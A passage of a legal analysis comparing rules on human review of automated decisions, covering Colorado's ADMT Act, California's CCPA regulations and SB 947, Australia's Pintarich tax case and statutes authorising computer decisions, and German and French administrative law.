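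The department adopted its rules on 19 November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool may materially influence a decision under the rules: the person responsible for the decision reviews the tool's output; the output filters, organises or narrows the information considered; or the tool makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. In the Denver example, the manager's look at the rating could be enough to count as material influence.

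### The notice and the 30-day explanation

Before a company uses such a tool, it must give consumers a clear and conspicuous notice and tell them how to get more information. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the online application form, is enough. Applicants may well overlook it, as they do most such links.

A company has further duties after an adverse outcome, which can be a refusal, a termination, a material cut or materially worse terms than similar consumers receive. Within 30 days of the decision, it must send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain the consumer's rights and offer a simple way to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. It may withhold trade secrets but must tell the consumer when it does.

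The law requires companies to disclose the tool's role in the decision but does not expressly require them to give the reasons behind it. The property company could tell the woman that an automated system had rated her application and that an employee had considered the rating, without telling her what was wrong with the application. The Colorado Department of Law's first draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, dated 11 August, would have required companies to state the principal reasons specifically and disclose any score that was among them. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not have been specific enough.

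Lawyers differed on whether the October draft still required a statement of the principal reasons. Mondaq wrote that the draft had removed this as a separate requirement, though the phrase survived in several examples, while the National Law Review still listed the principal reasons among the required contents. The difference matters to people who want to contest a refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court required an explanation that lets people give their side, which is hard to provide without reasons.

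Consumers can also have the company correct factual errors in the data it used, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the woman's file lists an eviction that never happened, she can have it removed. She can also ask for a human to review her case, though she cannot demand a different risk rating.

### What counts as meaningful human review

A person who suffers an adverse outcome may request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The law defines the review by its reviewer, who must be an individual designated by the deployer, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. It adds four requirements:

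- The reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence.
- The reviewer is trained to conduct the review.
- The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- The reviewer has access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors that produced it.

The company does not have to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose.

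The law does not define primary evidence, but in the rental case it would presumably mean documents such as pay slips, bank statements and the previous landlord's letter, not a rating derived from them. An employee who sees only the rating and a "confirm" button does not meet this requirement, even if she spends a long time on the decision.

A company can arrange a reviewer's authority, training and access in advance, but the reviewer can still accept the system's output every time. The rule against defaulting to the output concerns that behavior. As with Uber's review team, a regulator could tell whether reviewers agreed after real consideration or out of habit only by looking at records of the reviews. The August draft would have required companies to keep these records, including timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification.

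These elements resemble the ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement. In Colorado, they describe a review that the consumer can request after a decision goes against them, and they do not determine whether the law applies.

### A machine may refuse first

The property company may therefore let its agent refuse the woman and send the letter with no employee involved, as long as it gives the notices and offers review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, it would first need an exception to the prohibition. In Colorado, she has to ask for review herself, perhaps while she is looking for somewhere else to live. If applicants request review as rarely as UnitedHealth's patients allegedly appealed, a company that refuses 500 people a year would get one request.

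According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), the law has "no categorical human-review exception," so a company's duties apply even if a human reviews each output before the decision, as long as the output is still more than a trivial factor in that decision. The firm adds that the output usually will be, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives companies such as Uber a reason to add token reviewers. A Colorado company gains almost nothing from a token reviewer, since it owes the same notice and explanation with or without one. The drawback is that it also gains little from a careful reviewer. If a leasing manager spends an hour on an application before rejecting it, the applicant can still request review by a second person, although the company might argue that another review would add too little to be commercially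 reasonable.

### Clerical tools and general chatbots

Two exclusions matter for AI agents. The first covers a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The second, an exclusion from the definition of a consequential decision, applies only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

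An agent that summarises 30 rental applications for a leasing manager is doing clerical work, but one that puts the best applications on top is ranking people. A summary falls between the two if the agent adds a phrase such as "unstable income history" without being asked, because that is an inference about a person. The line is harder to draw because organising is one of the excluded tasks, yet Barnes & Thornburg's list includes outputs that "organize" the information considered in the decision. The word "solely" probably decides most cases. A company that wants to rely on this exclusion should instruct the agent to report facts with their source and leave out assessments.

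The second exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such a decision.

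The provider of a general-purpose agent can meet the second condition with one sentence in its terms, but the first condition refers to the intention of "a person", not only the provider's. Once the property company sets the agent up to assess tenants, a person has configured it for a consequential decision, and the provider's policy no longer exempts that use. The exclusion also describes a chatbot, and an agent that opens an applicant's file, changes its status to "refused" and sends a letter does more than provide content.

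The same agent can therefore be outside the law when it answers a tenant's question about parking and inside it when it rates an applicant. When it rates an applicant, the duties fall mainly on the property company. Developers owe documentation only for uses they marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the product for, and a provider that prohibits consequential decisions has done none of these things for that use. The company's reviewer needs to understand the agent's limitations and the principal factors behind the rating, but in that case nobody has to supply this information. If the company cannot get it, it cannot carry out a meaningful human review as the law defines it.

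When a company buys a rating from a specialised firm, the SCHUFA ruling in Europe can make that firm responsible for an automated decision of its own. Under Colorado's October draft, the company that made the consequential decision remained the deployer even when a third party ran the tool, though it could contract for help.

### From the August draft to the adopted rules

Under the August draft, the human reviewer would have had to be independent wherever feasible, meaning someone who neither made the original decision nor reported to the person who did. Upper management would have been barred from steering the reviewer, and the company would have had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The draft also provided that "ADMT may not assist" in the review.

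The department's October draft relaxed the ban on tools. ADMT still could not perform the review, according to Mondaq, but other tools could help if they only summarised, organised, translated, drafted, routed or presented information. These are the clerical tasks listed in the law's exclusion. An agent could therefore prepare the file for the reviewer, but could not suggest whether to uphold the refusal. The draft also allowed external reviewers, as long as the company remained accountable and the contract kept it from influencing individual decisions. A firm that wants its contract renewed may still hesitate to overrule its client often.

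The National Law Review (2026) summary of the rules adopted on 19 November does not mention reviewer independence or the use of tools in the review. Companies should check the published rules on both points before they rely on October's wording. According to the summary, a company that declines human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence. The August draft had the same rule, so the department kept it through two rounds of comments.

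The cost of a review, the potential harm to the consumer, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff all help determine whether the review is commercially reasonable. Both drafts added a presumption that review is reasonable when the refusal is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. To rebut this presumption, a landlord would have had to show that review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome.

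The August draft illustrated this with an example in which a property company does not renew a tenant's lease because its tool predicts that she will not pay. Her data include rule violations but leave out that the company investigated some of them and found her not at fault. Rerunning the tool would not help because it would still lack that fact, so a person has to consider her evidence.

In another of the department's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the law, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. The authority to override is also meaningless if the reviewer only checks whether the software applied the threshold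 correctly. Perhaps a store card does not justify more effort, but "to the extent commercially reasonable" already allows for that, so the department did not need to call a technical check a meaningful human review.

Under the August draft, companies had 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and they had to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. The October version kept both time limits. A suspension would let the tenant in the example stay in her flat until the review was over. It would help the rental applicant less, because there would be nothing to suspend and someone else could move in within the 45 days.

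The adopted rules also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to the National Law Review. An agent that decides which borrowers in arrears may pay in instalments could therefore be making consequential decisions.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected to both the August and October drafts. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on its behalf that several provisions went beyond the law and that some were unworkable in practice. The Chamber wanted the rules to apply no earlier than twelve months after publication, or at least to take effect in stages. The department had offered only a non-binding promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw also criticised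 the department for not estimating the rules' cost to businesses.

The complaint about time is fair, because the department adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules become final only 20 days after publication, which has to wait for a formal opinion from the attorney general. But the legislature set the date of 1 January 2027, and the department can hardly postpone the law by rule.

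The Chamber also asked the department to narrow the presumption of material influence to the statutory standard. Its case is weaker here, because the law expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions about material influence, and the company is the one that knows how its staff use the tool. The better argument is that the presumption can be wrong. It treats agreement between two assessments as a sign that one influenced the other, but two careful assessments of the same applicant will often agree. At the hearing on 26 October, some speakers wanted a test based on how far the company relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Speakers also disagreed about whether a review is meaningful because of its quality and independence or because it changes the result.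 Quality seems the better measure, since a reviewer who confirms a correct refusal has done the job.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the department to strengthen the rules. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams also testified at the hearing, where consumer advocates warned against changes that could weaken consumers' position. The law's structure supports their concern, because a company can decline a review on grounds of cost and a consumer who disagrees cannot sue under the law.

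### Enforcement and the court order

Only the attorney general can enforce the law's duties on notices, records and human review. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation he considers correctable, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That will not pay for many investigations of how companies carry out human review. Existing discrimination law still applies, and people can sue under it when a company uses an automated decision tool to discriminate against them.

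xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 Act has continued even though the Act has been replaced. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the court's order in *xAI v. Weiser* gives xAI 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the new law. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December 2026. The attorney general may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court has ruled on xAI's motion. The firm notes that xAI might not file one.

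The order restricts the attorney general but does not postpone the law, which still takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must provide notices, explanations and reviews from that day, but if xAI files, nobody will be able to enforce those duties until the court has decided. If a Denver agent refuses someone's rental application in January, the applicant can ask for human review. If the company ignores the request, the applicant can complain to the attorney general, who may be unable to act for months.

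## California's rules for businesses and for dismissing workers

From 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's law takes effect, California businesses must also follow the rules on automated decisions in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). Six months later, a separate statute, Senate Bill 947, will forbid employers to dismiss or discipline a worker by relying on software alone. The regulations mostly let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it, while SB 947 requires the employer to involve a human whether or not the worker asks.

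### Businesses and decisions

The CCPA generally applies to for-profit companies that do business in California and meet one of three thresholds. According to the National Law Review, a company qualifies if it has annual revenue above $25 million, if it buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. The revenue figure may now be slightly higher, since the law's monetary amounts rose with inflation in January 2025. Government bodies and many non-profits are exempt.

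The rules on automated decisions cover "significant" ones, which determine whether someone gets financial services, housing, education, health care or work. Decisions about work include those on hiring, promotion, pay, suspension, termination and "independent contracting opportunities". A delivery platform that closes a contractor's account therefore probably makes a significant decision in California. Colorado's law protects only people in or seeking an employment relationship.

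The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft also covered decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency removed these to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. A health insurer's refusal to pay for a back operation therefore probably falls only under SB 1120. But the agency also deleted an exception that would have let companies deny an opt-out on grounds of security, fraud prevention or safety. A platform that closes accounts because of a fraud score gets no exemption on that ground, although its notices may omit details that would help fraudsters.

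### The trigger

The regulations apply to technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. The phrase suggests software that does most of the deciding, but the definition is narrower. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making only if the business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a human to count as involved, that person must meet all three parts of a test:

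- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

In the earlier example, the employee who clicked "confirm" on a courier's fraud score had the authority but saw only the score and one word of explanation. She would fail the second part of the test, so the company would be using automated decision-making technology. The test is close to the UK regulator's criteria for meaningful involvement, and like them it sets no minimum time per case.

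The rules exclude tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and databases only if they do not replace human decision-making. A spreadsheet formula that rejects every loan applicant below a certain score is covered if no one reviews the rejections.

The draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision, which would have brought California much closer to Colorado's test of material influence. In its statement of reasons, the agency says that commenters asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions, and that it chose to concentrate "at this time" on use without any human involvement, which it considers riskier. It may return to the question. For now, a Californian company can avoid the rules altogether by having a competent person study each case, as an EU company can under Article 22. If the person's involvement falls short of this, the rules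 still apply, and the company's notice to consumers must explain what the person does.

### Opting out, or appealing

Before a business uses such technology, it must give consumers a prominent notice. The notice must name the specific decision, explain how the software's output is used to make it, and describe how the business would decide about someone who opts out.

Opting out has to be easy. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, including a linked form if it deals with people online, and may not require them to create an account. If someone opts out before the software has processed their data, the business may not start processing it. If they opt out later, the business must stop within 15 business days. It generally cannot ask them to change their mind for 12 months.

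The regulations require a business to describe its alternative process for a loan applicant who opts out of automated decision-making, but they set no standard for that process, so it is unclear what she would get instead. The same software falls outside the definition of automated decision-making technology once a human meets the three-part test for human involvement. A business could perhaps still give her score to a loan officer who then examines her file properly, so the software could still influence the decision.

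A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to use the output, analyse it with other relevant information and consider whatever the person submits. Unlike Colorado's right to review, the appeal has no exception for cases where it would not be commercially reasonable, so a business that finds appeals too expensive has to offer the opt-out.

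The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and it will usually prefer the appeal. If it offers an opt-out, it must arrange another process for anyone who asks, including people the software would have accepted, whereas only people the software has refused are likely to appeal. The opt-out is more useful to a rental applicant, because the apartment may be gone by the time she appeals.

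Applicants may also forget that they can appeal. The agency dropped a proposal to make businesses notify people of adverse decisions, so applicants depend on the notice they saw when they applied. They can request information about the decision, except trade secrets, including how the software produced its output about them and how the business used it. Colorado requires companies to send an explanation without being asked.

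A business does not have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal under two further exceptions. One covers hiring and admission decisions, if the business uses the software only to assess how well the person would perform at work or in an educational programme. The other covers assigning work and setting pay. In either case, the software must work for its purpose and not unlawfully discriminate.

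### 400 applicants, 20 opened files

Suppose a company in Los Angeles advertises a job and 400 people apply. Its software scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants. The recruiter reads the top 20 CVs alongside their scores, interviews six people and hires one, and nobody opens the other 380 CVs.

For the top 20, the recruiter meets the three-part test, provided she understands how the software arrives at a score, so the company has not used automated decision-making technology on them. For the other 380, she had the authority to read further but did not look at the CVs, which are plainly relevant information. The regulations concern a decision about "a consumer", and she decided nothing about applicant 212 except to stop before reaching him. That counts against any argument by the company that she made a human decision about everybody by choosing the cut-off at 20.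 The regulations also give résumé-screening software as an example of a use that needs a notice. As with early filters under Article 22, the company has to notify all 400.

Under the hiring exception, the company owes the 380 no opt-out and no appeal if the software assesses only their ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicant 212 can ask for information and may learn his score, what produced it and that the recruiter did not open his file, but he cannot make anyone open it. If the software also predicts who will soon look for another job, the exception probably does not apply, because the regulations' definition of performance at work excludes a person's interest in other employment. The company would then have to offer the opt-out or the appeal.

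Much depends on whether the software works, which the company initially judges itself. The company must also carry out a risk assessment, by the end of 2027 if it was already using the software when the regulations took effect. If the agency or the attorney general demands the report, the company must supply it within 30 days.

If the same company hires in Denver, Colorado's law counts ranking as one way a tool can affect an outcome. The ranking decided which files the recruiter read, so it materially influenced the result for the 380 applicants whose files she didn't read, and very likely for the 20 whose files she did. All 399 unsuccessful applicants should therefore receive an explanation and can ask for human review. If 5% ask, someone has to review about 20 applications, unless the company can show that this is not commercially reasonable once it has filled the job.

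Reading the remaining 380 files at five minutes each would take the recruiter about 32 hours. In Los Angeles, the regulations would then no longer cover any of the recruitment, but in Denver the company would still have to provide the same letters and reviews. California therefore gives the employer more reason to read the files than Colorado, which gives almost none, though the hiring exception weakens California's incentive.

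### The 2026 law on dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, adds sections 1520 to 1526.7 to the Labor Code. It covers both public and private employers but does not cover hiring, so it would not have helped applicant 212.

The law covers "automated decision systems", meaning processes based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion. An AI agent that reviews a worker's record and recommends dismissal fits this definition. An agent that only compiles a dated list of incidents may not, because a list is not obviously a simplified output.

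An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision before it takes effect. The human can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to make the decision.

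Even with a human involved, an employer may not use a system to infer protected characteristics such as religion, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it.

TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that the human must bring their own evidence, but the law's text demands less. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because she packs 62 boxes an hour and the target is 80. A manager who opens the scanner log and finds 62 has arguably corroborated the output using the same data that produced it. If her conveyor belt kept stopping, the output is misleading, but the manager will learn this only by asking her, which the law does not require. The Amsterdam judges, by contrast, counted it against Uber that the company had not shown it contacted drivers.

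The employer must give the dismissed worker a separate written notice with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated its output, and name a person she can contact. If she asks, the employer must also describe the data about her that the system used.

Employers will be tempted to claim that the software was only one factor among several, and the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies". The legislature anticipated part of this problem, so once someone has shown that a system was used to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules, which will be difficult without records of what its managers looked at.

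The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors can bring cases. The law does not expressly let workers sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismisses 40 people might owe $20,000 if each dismissal counts as one violation. Punitive damages and legal fees in a lawsuit are probably a stronger deterrent. Unions can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that contains its own protection against management by algorithm, and the law exempts some aircraft and defence work under federal rules or contracts.

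### The bill Newsom vetoed

A year earlier, on 13 October 2025, Newsom had vetoed SB 7, a bill of the same name by the same senator, Jerry McNerney. In his veto message, which the National Law Review quotes, he shared the concern that unregulated systems can harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* gives basic scheduling software as an example of such a tool. Newsom also feared that the bill would stop companies from using customer ratings to reward good workers, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), and complained that it did not directly address incidents of misuse.

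The following table compares the vetoed text, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), with the law he signed.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To affected workers and job applicants | None |
| Customer ratings | Never the only or primary input | No such limit |
| The human's task | Review the output and gather other relevant information, "if any" | Corroborate the decision, if necessary only from the system's own data |
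| Output nobody can corroborate | No express rule | The employer may not use it |
| Proof of compliance | No special rule | The employer's burden once use of a system is shown |

The signed law addresses the governor's objections by dropping the advance notices and the limit on ratings. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes the vetoed bill as covering virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. The bill's notice requirements were that broad, but its human review requirement already applied only to discipline, termination and account deactivation. The new law's review requirement is stricter in some ways, because a reviewer's doubts can now block the use of the automated system's output.

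The biggest loss is the protection of contractors, which app-based drivers would have needed most. The privacy regulations may still protect them if the platform is large enough. Those regulations also still apply to employers under SB 947, and their exceptions for hiring and for assigning work and pay do not extend to dismissals. From January to July 2027, a Californian company may therefore let software alone dismiss someone if it gave notice and offers an opt-out or an appeal. From July, SB 947 requires a human to corroborate the decision. A manager who checks the scanner log but has no power to stop the dismissal would satisfy SB 947, but the decision would still count as automated under the privacy regulations, and the worker would keep her opt-out or appeal. A manager who examines all the relevant evidence and can decide either way would satisfy both sets of rules.

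## The Pintarich tax case and statutes that never mention machines

California's 2026 law on dismissals specifies when a human must review software's output. Most statutes that give powers to officials do not mention software, often because they predate the idea of letting a program decide. They refer to "the Commissioner" or "the Minister", and a court may have to work out whether those words implicitly reserve the decision to a person. Pintarich, the best-known Australian case on this question, began with a letter about interest on a tax debt.

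### A letter that nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich had not filed his tax returns on time for four years, and in November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) told him he owed A$1,156,787.72. About $335,000 of this was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all of the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Celantano and Pintarich then spoke on the phone and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. The officer noted that Pintarich would pay the tax itself "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that once he had paid, it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to show his bank.

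A few days later Celantano keyed some data into one of the ATO's hundreds of letter templates. The system produced a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner and sent it from another location. In the letter, the ATO agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. This was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone, so the letter seemed to waive nearly all the interest. Celantano had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. The bank relied on the letter in lending Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date.

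The ATO continued to treat his request as open. It refused full remission in May 2015, called the letter an error that August, and waived part of the interest in May 2016. Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision, since an official who has already used a power of this kind cannot use it again. His case therefore depended on whether anyone had made a decision about the interest in December 2014.

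### Why the majority found no decision

Pintarich lost by two judges to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that, on a natural reading of the letter, the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was the outward act, but no authorised person had reached the conclusion that the interest should be waived.

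Celantano had not decided whether to waive the interest because he thought he lacked the authority. An internal policy limited officers at his level to waivers of $75,000, although legally he could have waived any amount. He had decided to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay, but the majority treated that as a separate matter.

The majority took its two-part description of a decision from a refugee case. In that case a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his conclusion became final. The judges saw no reason why the description should not also fit a tax waiver, though they accepted that it might not suit every issue. They conceded that the result might look unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

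That is less reassuring given that the ATO used the same template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018, according to its response to the judgment, which Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* quotes. Most of those letters presumably reflected what the officer meant, but an officer who never sees the final text can't know which ones did not. The ATO replaced the unclear wording. It also denied that the case laid down any principle for "intelligent" decision-making systems, because an individual officer had been responsible for the decision.

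That is correct on the facts of the case, since the software only filled in a form. The problem would be more acute if an AI agent assessed a waiver request and wrote the answer. On the majority's reasoning, the agent's letter would not be a decision unless an authorised person had reached the same conclusion.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have decided for Pintarich. He asked whether sending the letter was within the ATO's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the ATO had given him the request, and he had deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr thought it would make no difference if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a typing error and signed it unread. Court orders are also decisions even when they fail to express what the judge intended, and they stand until somebody corrects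 them.

He did set a limit. If a dog catcher sent out tax demands, he would not have made even an apparent decision, and people could ignore the demands.

Kerr's main objection was that the majority's rule lets an authority send a letter that looks like a decision and later disown it by saying what its officer had been thinking, which the recipient cannot know. The ATO had also disowned only part of the letter, because it still accepted that the payment date was a decision. Kerr pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter as well, and may have lent money it otherwise would not have.

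Several Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, with humans involved only if somebody sought a review. Kerr thought that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and warned that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

On Kerr's view, a government that doesn't want to be bound by a decision has to show that it was legally defective and cannot just say that nobody made it. The worry is that a software fault could bind the government to thousands of waivers that nobody wanted to grant. But an authority can sometimes treat a decision as void if it rests on a serious legal error, and decide again. The ATO chose not to argue this against Pintarich.

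The majority's rule has odd results when a request is refused. If an AI agent had refused the waiver and no officer had looked at the request, the request would still be open on the majority's reasoning. But the taxpayer would have a letter saying it had been refused, and he might have no decision to challenge. On Kerr's reasoning, the refusal is at least an apparent decision, so he can ask a court to set it aside.

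### What later courts and commentators made of it

In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called the refusal a missed opportunity and doubted that such cases would be rare, given how many agencies were automating their work. Huggins (2021) later described the mismatch between courts that require a human mental process for a valid decision and agencies that make many decisions with little or no human input.

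The Federal Court of Australia returned to the question in February 2026, in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*. The Commissioner regulates online safety and can order platforms to remove seriously abusive posts. Anyone affected by such an order can ask a tribunal to reconsider it. An official who received a complaint about Celine Baumgarten's post on X concluded that the post probably did not meet the legal definition of abuse. She still asked X to remove it, using the platform's portal for legal requests and citing the Online Safety Act. X blocked the post in Australia a little over an hour later.

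The Commissioner argued that the tribunal had nothing to review because the official had meant to send only an informal request. All three judges rejected this. They assessed the request objectively, including how X had understood it, and held that the official's state of mind was not decisive.

Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, thinks the new ruling may soften *Pintarich*. If people would reasonably read a system's output as a decision, it may no longer matter that no official turned their mind to it. In *Actions speak louder than intent*, the law firm Moray & Agnew advises treating *Pintarich* "with caution", although the ruling did not overturn it.

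*Baumgarten* does not go that far. The official had thought about the post before acting, and two of the three judges stressed that she "went through a mental process". They declined to discuss decisions made without human thought, and saw nothing in the *Pintarich* majority's reasons directly inconsistent with their own. The two cases also answer different questions. A tribunal can review a decision that an official had no legal power to make, because otherwise the worst decisions would escape review. Pintarich wanted to hold the ATO to its letter, not have it reviewed.

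The third judge, Justice Horan, distinguished *Pintarich* partly because Pintarich had not used any review rights in the tribunal, according to Moray & Agnew. This distinction seems weak, since taxpayers cannot have a tribunal reconsider the merits of a decision on waiving this interest, as the Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026) notes.

Boughey suggests that Pintarich might have lost under the objective test too, because it may not have been reasonable to read the letter as a waiver. But all three judges in his appeal read it roughly that way. The better argument for the ATO is that, three days after the letter, it sent him a new statement showing the interest still growing.

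### Statutes that let a computer decide

A legislature can avoid this dispute by authorising machines to make decisions. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which dates from 2001, lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and exercise powers under specified parts of migration law. The Minister is then "taken to have" made the program's decisions, so courts do not have to look for a mental process. If the program malfunctions, section 495B lets the Minister substitute another decision, but only one more favourable to the applicant. The government therefore bears the risk of errors in the applicant's favour, whereas in *Pintarich* the taxpayer bore it.

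Such provisions are common. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly let computers decide. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, now states in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express authority if it makes an administrative decision under legislation itself. The office also asks drafters to name, by position, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility. The responsible party can be the Minister or the head of the agency, neither of whom is likely to have seen the case, or in some cases the agency itself, which is not a natural person.

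Express authority doesn't make the program's method lawful. Under Robodebt, a scheme that began a decade ago, the Australian government used averaged annual income data to claim that people on benefits had been overpaid. It wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023. Benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot show, so a clerk who did the same calculation by hand would also have broken the law.

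The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to audit it. The government has been slow to respond. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025, and in September 2026 a government spokesperson said consultations were continuing. That month Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, it would require transparency, human oversight and review rights, but the government seemed unlikely to support it.

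Meanwhile the government has proposed a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. According to Barlow's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, the bill would permit automation even where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or the forming of a state of mind. The last phrase could almost be a response to *Pintarich*. The change is smaller than the headline suggests, since section 495A already covers powers that the Minister "may" exercise, but if the bill passed, no one could argue that Parliament had overlooked the human judgement involved.

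Naming a responsible minister does little to help someone who wants a person to reconsider their case. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) criticises some of these systems because people can seek a review of their assessment, but the reviewer can only order another one, which the system again decides. If that is right, the human reviewer has no power over the outcome.

### Germany and France

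Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has a margin of judgement when it applies an open-ended term, such as a candidate's suitability, and courts review its assessment only in part. The section also confirms that an act with no human will behind it can still be an administrative act, which removed a doubt much like the one in *Pintarich*.

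Section 35a permits full automation only if a law or regulation allows it and the decision involves no discretion. A rule that gives everybody over 65 a free bus pass leaves no discretion, but the authority still may not fully automate it until a law or regulation allows this. A small waiver "in special circumstances" does involve discretion, so section 35a rules out full automation, however good the software is.

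The tax and social security codes have their own provisions, which leave out the condition about discretion and let a machine finish a case unless there is a reason for an official to handle it individually. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing something the program cannot process in a free-text box on the return. An official then handles the case, and the taxpayer does not have to appeal first.

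In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council, which can examine laws before they take effect, upheld a law that relaxed a ban on automated decisions dating from 1978. Members of the Senate had challenged the change. The Council noted that the authority had to define the rules and criteria in advance and that the law contained safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm, and if a person appeals to it, it must make a new decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone. These automated decisions may not use sensitive data.

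The Council added its own requirement that the authority control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore may not be the sole basis for an individual decision.

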